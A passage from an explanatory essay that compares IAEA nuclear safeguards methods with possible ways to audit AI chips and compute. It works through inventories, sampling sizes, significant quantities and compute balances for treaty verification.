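# Whether IAEA safeguards infrastructure and inspector expertise transfer to auditing AI compute

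## Nuclear safeguards, AI compute and what could transfer

The Department of Safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that states use their nuclear material and facilities only for peaceful purposes. In recent years policymakers, company executives and researchers have debated an "IAEA for AI", an international body that would check how states and companies use the very large computers on which they build and run advanced AI models. Much of that debate concerns the institution as a whole. A narrower question is whether the seals, cameras, laboratories, accounting methods and inspectors that nuclear safeguards rely on would be useful in a data centre. The answer depends on what they do now and what auditing AI compute would involve.

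### How safeguards work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under that agreement, the state first reports its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors then check the report. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, describes this as checking whether the state's declarations are correct and complete.

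Inspectors need different methods to check whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Suppose a state declares one fuel factory with a certain stock of uranium. The declaration is correct if the uranium is there in the stated amount and form, which inspectors can establish by measuring it at the factory. It is complete only if the state has no second factory that it left off the list, and measurements at the first factory can't show that. To check completeness, the IAEA relies on the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's Board of Governors, describes additional protocols as indispensable for the Agency to give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements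 in force, and 144 of them also had additional protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that the Department uses. The first is what the state reports, whether by obligation or voluntarily. The second is what the IAEA collects itself, mostly through inspections and other fieldwork. The third is everything else relevant, including news reports, scientific papers, the Agency's databases, and what one state volunteers about another. Analysts compare the streams with each other, and Krawec credits this cross-checking with making the system work. If a state reports no enrichment work while its firms import centrifuge parts, the mismatch will prompt questions even though the state's own accounts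 are consistent.

For each state, a team of IAEA staff called the state evaluation group works out the routes by which that state could obtain material for a bomb. A route might involve diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a hidden one. The group then estimates how long the state would need on each route to process a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA sorts the routes into those that take up to two years, two to five years, and more than five years. It checks short routes, and routes through sensitive material such as highly enriched uranium, more often and more intensively. To detect steps that a state might take in secret, the IAEA relies on analysis at headquarters and on field visits, particularly those under the additional protocol.

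Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion for each state, worded according to how much the evidence supports. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. A weaker one covers only declared material. The latest results appear in El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news report on the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2025. The Agency applied safeguards for 190 states that year. Of the 138 with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, 75 received the broader conclusion. The other 63 received the weaker one because the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. Another 32 states had a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol, and their conclusions also covered only declared material.

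The IAEA drew no conclusion for 11 states. These states still have an outdated version of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The old version suspends both the state's duty to send an initial report and the Agency's right to verify anything there. A full agreement doesn't guarantee a conclusion either. The European Union noted that in 2025 the IAEA could not draw any conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, and blamed Iran's lack of cooperation for the Agency's inability to verify the country's highly enriched uranium.

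The five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the NPT (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept safeguards under voluntary offer agreements. The IAEA explains that its conclusion for these states covers only material in selected facilities, and that they may withdraw material from safeguards as their agreements provide. The IAEA therefore has its deepest verification experience in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, whereas any agreement on advanced AI would have to bind the United States and China first of all.

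### The size of the operation

The IAEA is small for its range of responsibilities. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026) lists about 2,500 employees for the whole Agency, which also promotes nuclear power, works on nuclear safety and provides technical assistance. Member states had still not paid €124.2 million of their regular contributions for 2025, nearly one third of the total according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. That implies a regular budget of a little over €370 million, which also covers more than safeguards.

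With a part of those resources the Department carried out nearly 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2025, at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, as El Balad reported from the Safeguards Statement. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) adds the equipment side, from a video that the Agency showed at its symposium in November 2026. In the same year the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples. (The video gave the number of states as 191, one more than the Safeguards Statement.)

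Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Massimo Aparo, the head of the Department, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. They carried out about 3,000 verification activities that year, an average of between four and five days each. If each calendar day represents one inspector, fewer than 40 inspectors were at work in the world's safeguarded facilities on an average day. Seals and cameras monitor the sites when inspectors are away. This suggests that the IAEA would have few inspectors to lend to a new regime for AI.

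### AI compute

"AI compute" means both AI chips and the calculations they perform. An AI chip is a specialised processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) made for data centres, that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A data centre houses the chips in racks, powers and cools them, and links them with fast cables so that many thousands can work on one problem together.

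Those calculations fall into two broad kinds, training and inference. In a training run, the chips pass a very large amount of text, images or other data through a model and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training the biggest models takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. The same chips can do both, as well as scientific computing unrelated to AI. The workload of a group of chips is whatever it is computing at a given time, including the code, data and model.

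Inspectors can use instruments to distinguish weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel because the two differ physically. The comparison with AI chips is awkward because a chip used last month for a forbidden training run is physically the same as one used for permitted inference. Inspectors who know that someone has a chip can therefore work out what the owner could have computed, but very little about what the owner did compute.

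There is no treaty on AI compute, and Krawec notes that there is no international regulatory body for AI either. For now, developers test their own models and publish the results in documents called system cards. Government institutes and private evaluators also test some models, mostly on terms the developer accepts.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a verifier would have to show under such an agreement. It is a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, and it draws on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and the team's own analysis. It covers only large-scale AI compute, defined as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It divides the problem into uses of compute that the inspected party has reported and uses that it has not disclosed.

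For declared uses, the verifier must establish that the models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims. It must also establish that the models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, such as an acceptable result on a test of whether a model helps people build weapons of mass destruction. For undeclared uses, the verifier must account for everything that known data centres have been doing, and satisfy itself that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules.

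The IAEA's concepts of correctness and completeness carry over to AI compute, but only loosely. In nuclear safeguards, completeness is mostly about undeclared sites. In AI, it is just as much about undeclared activity at the site being audited. An operator could show an auditor a lawful training run on four fifths of its chips and not disclose what the remaining fifth is doing. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since the IAEA's analysis of routes to a bomb includes the misuse of declared plants. But misusing a plant requires someone to bring material in, process it and take it out again, whereas a hidden computation needs little beyond the chips already in the building, electricity, and some code and data.

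Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of meeting these goals, which they call layers. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices: network taps, which copy data passing between chips, and sensors that record physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The team treats satellite images and open-source information, which the IAEA uses routinely, only as supplements because it considers them less robust. The layers that rely on people could start soon, but the technical ones would probably remain open to circumvention until research has advanced a good deal further. The team acknowledges that even a perfect system could confirm only that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, not whether that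 limit makes anyone safer.

### What would count as a transfer

Whether IAEA safeguards infrastructure and expertise transfer to AI compute depends on what "transfer" means. In the most literal sense, the same equipment and people would move from nuclear work to AI work. A seal that reveals whether someone has opened a container of nuclear material could in principle go on a cabinet of servers. But the IAEA's robotic Cherenkov viewing device, which checks spent fuel in storage ponds by detecting the faint light around it, would be useless in a data centre because there is no such light to detect.

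A nuclear safeguards procedure can transfer to AI compute even when almost all the equipment inspectors use for it has to change. The operator of a nuclear facility draws up an itemised list of what it holds, and inspectors compare the list with the actual stock. Inspectors can do the same with chips, checking serial numbers instead of using a radiation detector.

In the loosest sense, what could transfer is six decades of lessons about designing verification systems, though these would not supply inspectors or instruments for data centres. One example is "safeguards by design", the practice of considering inspection while a plant is still being designed. A World Nuclear News *Viewpoint* article on industry's role in safeguards argues that this lightens the operational burden and reduces the risk of costly retrofitting. The lesson applies to AI with some force. According to Baker and colleagues,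 the strongest form of network taps needs redesigned hardware around the chips, and insecure chips might need replacing before on-chip checks could work. Every data centre built without considering verification adds to the cost of these changes.

Whether something transfers also depends on the rule that the auditor has to check. Three simple rules serve as examples from here on:

- The location rule: chips must stay where their owner has declared them to be.
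- The shutdown rule: chips must stay switched off.
- The use rule: chips may run only permitted workloads.

A commercial tool already supports a weaker form of the location rule. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) describes plans by chip designer NVIDIA for location checks at foreign "neoclouds", companies whose business is renting out AI chips. NVIDIA has given no start date. Reuters described the tool as a step against chip smuggling. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to notice that a chip has gone abroad, but an agreement between rival states would need checks precise enough to distinguish a declared data centre from a warehouse across town.

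The shutdown rule is the crudest of the three and perhaps the closest to being enforceable. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, argues in the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking workloads are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. The post's assessment agrees with what Baker and colleagues found about the state of the technical layers.

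The use rule is the most demanding to check, because an auditor needs to know what the chips computed, and the owner will usually regard that information as a trade secret or a state secret. Most of the agreements people want, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a duty to test models before release, are use rules.

It helps to have one site in mind. Imagine a declared data centre with 100,000 AI chips. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 FLOP per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The numbers are round ones, for ease of arithmetic:

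- Peak computing rate: 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a day. Real workloads achieve only part of this.
- Power: 100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW, or 140 megawatts.

Under the location rule, the auditor of this site must track 100,000 small, valuable and portable chips. Under the shutdown rule, the auditor must confirm that a 140-megawatt load has stopped and does not resume. Under the use rule, the auditor must account for up to 8.6 × 10^24 operations a day. Missing even a small share of the chips matters under each rule. Five per cent of the site is 5,000 chips, which draw only 7 megawatts but still fall within the "thousands of AI chips" that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

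### Krawec's mapping of 24 tools

Krawec's study, which appeared in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI in July 2026, is the most systematic comparison so far of IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents. She takes no position on whether the world should have an IAEA for AI. She objects that critics have tended to reject the idea of such an organisation as a whole, citing general differences in the technology, in enforceability or in the role of states, without examining the tools that the IAEA's Department of Safeguards uses.

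She breaks the three streams of information into 24 verification tools, records the purpose and technical details of each, and asks whether it has an analogue in AI, considering model development and compute separately. She then considers four kinds of feasibility. Technical feasibility depends on how complex the tool would be to build, and institutional feasibility on whether it would need many states to cooperate or one party could act alone. Political feasibility depends on which parties would be interested, willing and able to act, and temporal feasibility on whether the tool could be in place within about a year or would take many years, even decades.

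Krawec discusses three of the tools at length and rates each differently. She gives the highest rating to the IAEA's Open Source Information System, a database that gathers news, government publications, scientific articles and social media posts by keyword. The system refreshes twice a day and tags each item by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard the entries by hand. An AI version could collect announcements of new models, company disclosures, patents and information on hardware shipments. She rates the AI version's feasibility as high because independent researchers could build it without the consent of any state or developer.

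Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states send the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as extra trade data or more frequent reports. AI developers might likewise add summaries of compute use, incident reports and adversarial testing results to the system cards they already publish. This depends entirely on the companies' willingness, though Krawec thinks the prospect of legislation might encourage them.

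The physical inventory listing, the itemised account of nuclear material that a facility must submit, receives the low rating. Its counterpart would be a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre: chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers the idea conceptually sound, but there is no central body with the power to demand such reports.

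The ratings measure how soon somebody could begin work on each tool, not how much the tool would prove once it was running. The database comes first because it needs nobody's permission, though Krawec concedes that its coverage would be incomplete. The hardware inventory is arguably the simplest of the three to produce, since any competent operator of our 100,000-chip site already keeps records of what it owns, but it comes last because nobody can compel the operator to hand them over. If the tools were rated by how much they would prove, the order might well be reversed. Any check of the location rule would have to start with a mandatory inventory, whereas a collection of public documents could at most suggest where to look. None of the three would reveal what the chips had computed.

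The study has other limits. The ratings are Krawec's judgement alone, and she gives no formula for combining the four kinds of feasibility into a single grade. Nobody has tested the AI versions of the tools, and she lists building the database and doing closer case studies of more tools as future work. She also largely assumes that IAEA safeguards have succeeded, which is reasonable for much of the world but harder to defend for Iran in 2025. Her more general recommendation is better supported. She proposes that AI verification copy the IAEA's practice of comparing separate streams of information, in this case open sources, voluntary disclosures, and third-party work such as inspections and compute monitoring. This is a design lesson in the sense above, and applying it doesn't require the IAEA's staff or instruments.

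## Counting chips by the methods of nuclear material accountancy

The hardware inventory that Krawec rated least feasible corresponds to one document in nuclear material accountancy. In this procedure, the operator of a nuclear plant keeps records of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check whether the records are correct. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains the procedure and gives current values for it. Nearly every step has a counterpart for AI chips, and some steps are much easier with chips.

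### The material balance

The first step is to divide the plant into material balance areas. A material balance area is a zone for which the operator can determine how much nuclear material enters, leaves and is present. A fuel factory might have one area for the workshop that handles uranium powder and another for the store of finished fuel. The operator records every receipt and shipment. The book inventory is the result of the last physical count, plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. From time to time the operator also takes a physical inventory, which means measuring what is actually there. The difference between the two is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

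MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of the increases, Y is the sum of the decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a workshop starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. The books then show 520 kg, so if the operator measures 517 kg, the MUF is 3 kg. That 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes, somebody may have taken it, or the scales may be slightly off, and the equation alone can't distinguish between these causes.

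Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports to the IAEA, and they measure a random sample of the material themselves. They need to do both because a thief can hide a loss in two ways. He can adjust the records so that the missing amount becomes part of the material unaccounted for (MUF), and hope that it passes for measurement error. Or he can leave the records showing the material still in place, in which case inspectors will discover the theft only by measuring the containers he took it from.

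### Countable items and bulk material

How well this works depends on the form of the material. A fuel assembly, which is a bundle of fuel rods, is an item because it has an identity and inspectors can count it. Bulk material includes powders, liquids, gases and large numbers of small pieces, such as fuel pellets, that nobody identifies individually. According to the IAEA, MUF should be zero in an area that holds only items, and any other result points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. The IAEA expects some MUF in areas that handle bulk material, because no measurement is perfect and some material always remains in the equipment.

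Measurement errors that are small in percentage terms can be large in kilograms. The IAEA's figures for the measurement error in closing a material balance, which date from the 1970s, are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for making uranium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, the separation of plutonium from used fuel. Each figure is one standard deviation. For a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its material balance once a year, 1% is 80 kg, ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg for plutonium.

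A statistical test can do little with a balance like that. A common approach is to investigate when MUF is more than two standard deviations from zero, which here means 160 kg. If nothing is missing, measurement error alone will push MUF above 160 kg about 2.3% of the time. If a thief has taken 8 kg, the chance rises to about 2.9%. The operator can close the books more often, using an IAEA method called near real time accountancy, so that less plutonium passes through the plant in each period. But repeating the measurement doesn't correct the error from a scale that always reads slightly high.

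AI chips are items with serial numbers, so the only errors in counting them are mistakes that a recount would fix. Suppose our example site, treated as one material balance area, begins a quarter with 100,000 chips, receives 4,000, sells 1,500 and scraps 500. The books show 102,000, and the auditor should find exactly that many, with the right serial numbers. A shortfall of even one chip would need an explanation. In this respect, a data centre resembles a store of fuel assemblies and is much easier to account for than a reprocessing plant.

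The IAEA's simple item accounting applies where items stay intact while they are at the facility. Chips, however, sit on boards inside servers, which technicians open to replace failed parts. If the books list only servers, an operator could remove chips without changing the count. The books therefore have to list individual chips, or auditors need a way to know that nobody has opened a server since their last check.

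### What would be a significant quantity of chips?

*Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (Larrimore 2012) quotes the objective of the standard safeguards agreement as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. The IAEA has put numbers on both "significant" and "timely". A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20% enrichment. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing. Timeliness depends on conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for either in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium below 20% enrichment.

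The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary used these estimates to set goals for how quickly to detect a sudden diversion. The goal was one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium without substantial amounts of fission products, the radioactive residue that builds up in reactor fuel. This category included plutonium separated from used fuel. The goal was three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel and one year for material that would need further enrichment or irradiation. The 2022 edition no longer lists these periods among its safeguards concepts, although it still mentions timeliness goals when explaining how often inspectors visit. It defines detection time more flexibly, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a particular route to a bomb.

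*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. If that is right, the 80 kg of uncertainty at our reprocessing plant would be about 80 significant quantities. The dispute is over how little material a competent designer needs, which is a question about physics.

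For chips there is no such physical minimum. Any number of chips can eventually perform any number of operations, so a significant quantity has to come from a threshold that somebody has chosen. The EU's AI Act, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk. Suppose an operator diverts 1,000 chips from our site and runs them at 40% of their peak rate:

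- Computing rate: 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second.
- Daily total: 4 × 10^17 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.46 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Time to reach the threshold: 10^25 ÷ (3.46 × 10^22) ≈ 289 days.

The same calculation for other numbers of chips, and for a threshold ten times higher, gives the following:

| Chips diverted | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,894 | 28,935 |
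| 1,000 | 289 | 2,894 |
| 5,000 | 58 | 579 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 289 |

The IAEA can set the quantity of material it aims to detect separately from the time it allows for detection. For chips, the two are linked, because a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 289,000 chip-days, and a cheat can use many chips briefly or fewer chips for longer. Choosing a fixed "significant quantity" of chips therefore means deciding how long a secret training run to tolerate.

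There is a reasonable case for a threshold of 1,000 chips at a site of this size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that verification should aim to make violations much harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. The whole site could reach 10^25 FLOP in just under three days. Limiting a violator to fewer than 1,000 chips would meet the paper's target.

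If the significant quantity is 1,000 chips, auditors must visit more often than every 289 days, with enough margin for governments to respond. If they visit every three months, someone who removed the chips the day after one visit would have finished about 31% of the run by the next.

These figures would need revising far more often than the IAEA's, because the bomb-making potential of 8 kg of plutonium has not changed the way computing has. Ansari reports that the compute used to train the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Faster chips would also change the figures. If each chip were four times as fast, 1,000 of them would need only 72 days.

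### How many chips would auditors have to check?

Auditors wouldn't need to examine all 100,000 chips. An empty slot is easy to see, so a careful cheat would put a dummy in it, and the auditor's task would be to find at least one dummy or wrongly labelled chip in a random sample. The IAEA has a formula for the same problem with nuclear items:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of items, D is the number a cheat would have to remove or falsify to obtain the amount of concern, and β is the inspector's accepted chance of missing the violation.

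If the auditor checks n chips out of N, any particular dummy escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and all D dummies escape with probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. Krieger and Burr note in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the formula uses an approximation to the exact probability. The error is harmless here because the formula gives a sample slightly larger than necessary.

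Take N = 100,000, D = 1,000 and β = 0.05, so that the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. The formula gives 299.1, or 300 after rounding up. With only 100 dummies it gives 2,952. The IAEA's usual levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, and the table includes two of them for comparison:

| Chips missing or fake | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
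|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14 | 47 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 691 | 2,277 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 6,697 | 20,568 | 25,887 |

Looking for 1,000 missing chips takes about 300 checks. If each check takes ten minutes, that is 50 hours, or about seven person-days by the IAEA's measure, which counts one inspector on site for up to eight hours. Looking for 100 missing chips would take about 62 person-days, while the IAEA's rules cap routine inspection of a nuclear reactor at 50 person-days a year. Looking for ten would mean checking more than a quarter of the chips at the site. The workload depends heavily on how small a loss inspectors must detect, which is another reason to settle the significant quantity before planning the inspections.

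The sample size and the frequency of visits also depend on each other. A cheat who needs about 289,000 chip-days could get them from 793 missing chips over a year or about 9,650 over 30 days. An auditor who visits once a year must be able to detect the loss of 793 chips, which takes 378 checks. An auditor who visits every month must be able to detect the loss of 9,650, which takes only 32 checks per visit, or 384 a year. The total number of checks is almost the same, but an annual visit might come eleven months after a fast run had finished. Over a year, the monthly visits also have a combined chance of about 95% of detecting that at least one of 793 chips is missing, so they would probably catch a slow run too. Frequent small inspections therefore look better than rare large ones, provided that travel is cheap and the operator keeps granting access.

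All of this depends on spreading the sample over the whole site, which means more walking and more opened servers than checking every chip in a few racks. Suppose each rack holds 50 chips and the cheat has emptied 20 of the site's 2,000 racks. Checking six whole racks would cover 300 chips, the same number as before, but the chance that at least one of the six is among the 20 is only about 6%.

Mixed hardware can lead an auditor to check too few chips, because the IAEA's formula treats every item as holding the same amount of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary and the cheat takes as few items as possible. A cheat at a data centre would likewise take the fastest chips. Suppose 10,000 of the site's chips run at 10^15 FLOP per second and the other 90,000 run at a tenth of that speed. An auditor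 who used the average speed would conclude that the cheat had to take more than 5,200 chips to match 1,000 fast ones, and would make 57 checks. If the cheat took 1,000 fast chips, those 57 checks would have only a 43% chance of finding one.

To account for differences between items, the IAEA groups similar ones into strata and samples each stratum separately. If the fast chips had their own stratum, checking 30 of them would be enough for a 95% chance of detection. The method transfers fairly easily, but auditors would need an accurate list of chip models before they began.

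### How ready are physical counts?

Scher and Thiergart say physical inspection is technically feasible today. In their scheme, countries would report which data centres house AI chips, count the chips and keep an updated registry of owners and locations. Inspectors would visit and confirm that a random sample of the expected chips was present. Where visits were too infrequent to catch chips being moved, cameras and perimeter controls would monitor the site between visits. Scher and Thiergart rate the registry's feasibility as high and expect it could be ready in less than a year. They estimate that chips able to securely verify their own location are at least two years away.

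Krawec's low rating for the hardware inventory doesn't contradict this, because it reflects the fact that nobody has the power to demand one. Scher and Thiergart assume that the major powers already want an agreement badly enough to grant access, and they acknowledge that international inspections would be politically difficult. Neither rating is a reason to think the counting itself would be hard.

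Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rates each on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. It rates the records that cloud companies already keep for billing as currently deployable. These records show what hardware a customer used and for how many chip-hours, so they are the closest thing the industry has to an existing set of accounts. However, each company's records cover only its own cloud, and they omit chips that organisations run on their own premises. Ansari rates counters built into chips as "requires R&D" and finds that the mechanisms treaty verification needs most are generally the least mature. Auditors can read serial numbers in a data centre without any of that hardware.

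### What the books would leave out

A material balance depends on its opening inventory. If an operator leaves 5,000 chips off the first list and never mentions them again, PB and PE are both 5,000 too low, and MUF is zero every year. Scher and Thiergart point out that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Public estimates exist but are often very uncertain.

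An international body could start with manufacturers' sales records and draw up a world balance by subtracting the chips destroyed and the chips owners have declared from the chips made. It could also copy the IAEA's transit matching, which compares each shipment a sender reports with the receipt the recipient reports. But a world balance would be much less accurate than the balance for one building. If the world had five million AI chips and the old records were wrong by 1%, 50,000 chips would be unaccounted for, or 50 significant quantities by the measure used above. At that scale, bad records would make the chip balance uncertain, much as measurement error does for plutonium in solution.

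Smuggling makes the old records less reliable, because the seller's books may show a lawful buyer who no longer has the chips. Ansari observes that American export controls assume someone can verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but that the controls provide neither ability. A registry would need a good estimate of how many chips smugglers have already moved. Without one, nobody could tell whether a gap of 50,000 chips came from earlier smuggling or a new violation.

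New chips are easier to track. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record serial numbers there and follow each chip to its data centre. As new chips made up more of the world's computing power, the gaps in the old records would matter less, though an old chip in a warehouse could still be used.

Auditors must also be able to tell whether a chip is genuine, because a cheat can copy a serial number onto a dummy or an older chip. The IAEA separates the probability of selecting a false item from the probability of recognising it once selected. Checking more chips can compensate for an imperfect test, unless the test never recognises a fake. If a test recognised only half of the fakes, the 300 checks that gave a 95% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 fakes would give about 78%, and auditors would need 599 checks to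 get back to 95%.

Inspectors could time each selected chip on a standard calculation, which should expose an empty shell or a much slower chip. A stronger test is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Some current chips, including NVIDIA's H100, have such a key. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states, and anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another chip pass as the original. Nuclear inspectors are better off because they can measure an item's radiation instead of relying on data the item produces to identify itself.

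Resale would make the registry harder to maintain, because each sale would have to update the owner and location, and a data centre might sell its old chips in small lots to hundreds of buyers. The IAEA simplifies accounting for places with small amounts of nuclear material by letting a state group many of them in one "catch-all" balance area. A chip registry could do the same for small owners. But Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites, so a generous exemption for small owners could help developers evade the rules.

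Falsely recording chips as scrapped is an easier way to cheat. Nuclear operators can hide a theft by recording the material as waste or some other loss, and the IAEA warns that if nobody verifies such entries, operators can use them to set MUF to any figure they like. If our site writes off 2% of its chips as broken each year, that is 2,000 chips, twice the significant quantity, and the books will balance whether the chips were destroyed or diverted. Before removing any chip from the list, auditors would have to watch its destruction or examine the remains and match them to the serial number.

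## Accounting for what the chips computed

Suppose the auditor of our example site finds all 100,000 chips and confirms that every one is genuine. This shows that the site followed the location rule, but not whether it followed the use rule. In 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, the chips could have served customers or completed 31 training runs of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

Baker and colleagues note that a cap on how much computing power a party may own requires no checks on usage, so the auditor only has to establish that there are no large undeclared clusters. A rule about what chips may do requires a second set of accounts, which records the chips' operations, in addition to the one that counts the chips.

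### The compute balance

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The auditor adds up the workloads that the operator has declared and the auditor has verified, then compares the sum with everything the chips could have done. If too little is left over for a forbidden training run, the site passes. They rate the method's feasibility as medium and expect that it could be ready in less than a year. It amounts to this equation:

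Remainder = (N × H × U × T) − W

N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each, U is utilisation (the share of peak speed the chips achieve), T is the time in seconds, and W is the total of the declared workloads.

Developers already use the part in brackets to report single training runs, because the EU's guidelines on general-purpose models recommend it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of AI models, applies it with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second for the B200 chip. The report also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from a score, and counts the 32 scoring chips as a separate block. An auditor would have to apply the same formula to the whole building, including any work the operator would prefer not to report.

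The auditor can estimate W with a standard approximation for language models. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) puts training at about six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers and a token is a word or part of one. Inference takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and running it on the same amount of text about 2 × 10^24.

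The bracketed part is harder to pin down. For our site over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

- At peak speed: 10^20 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP.
- At 40% utilisation: about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.
- At 45% utilisation: about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Difference between the last two: about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

An auditor who assumes 40% utilisation when the operator achieves 45% would miss computation equal to nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even if every declared workload were real. To detect a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the auditor must know average utilisation to within about 1.3 percentage points.

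This target is easier to detect than the one for plutonium because it is a larger share of the total. A run of 10^25 FLOP is about 3.2% of what the site computes in a quarter at 40% utilisation, whereas 8 kg of plutonium is 0.1% of what the reprocessing plant described earlier handles in a year. If auditors could measure computing with the 1% error the IAEA expects for plutonium, the balance would work fairly well. But Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well engineers have matched the two. They know of no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with instruments attached.

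The balance also lacks a physical inventory. A plant operator who doubts the books can measure the plutonium again, but past computation leaves no stock to measure, so an auditor must rely on records made at the time. The remainder resembles material unaccounted for (MUF), but it is calculated by subtracting claimed use from estimated capacity.

### Utilisation and duplicated operations

Baker and colleagues propose three ways to draw up the balance. In the simplest, the auditor compares the number of chip-hours used with the number the declared work should have taken if the operator ran it efficiently. Our site has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the operator declares 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP of work, which fills all of those hours at 40% utilisation. If the auditor believes that a competent operator could reach 45%, the work should have taken 192 million chip-hours. The other 24 million,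 equal to about 11,100 chips running for the whole quarter, may have gone into a secret model, or the operator's engineers may just be less skilled than the auditor assumed.

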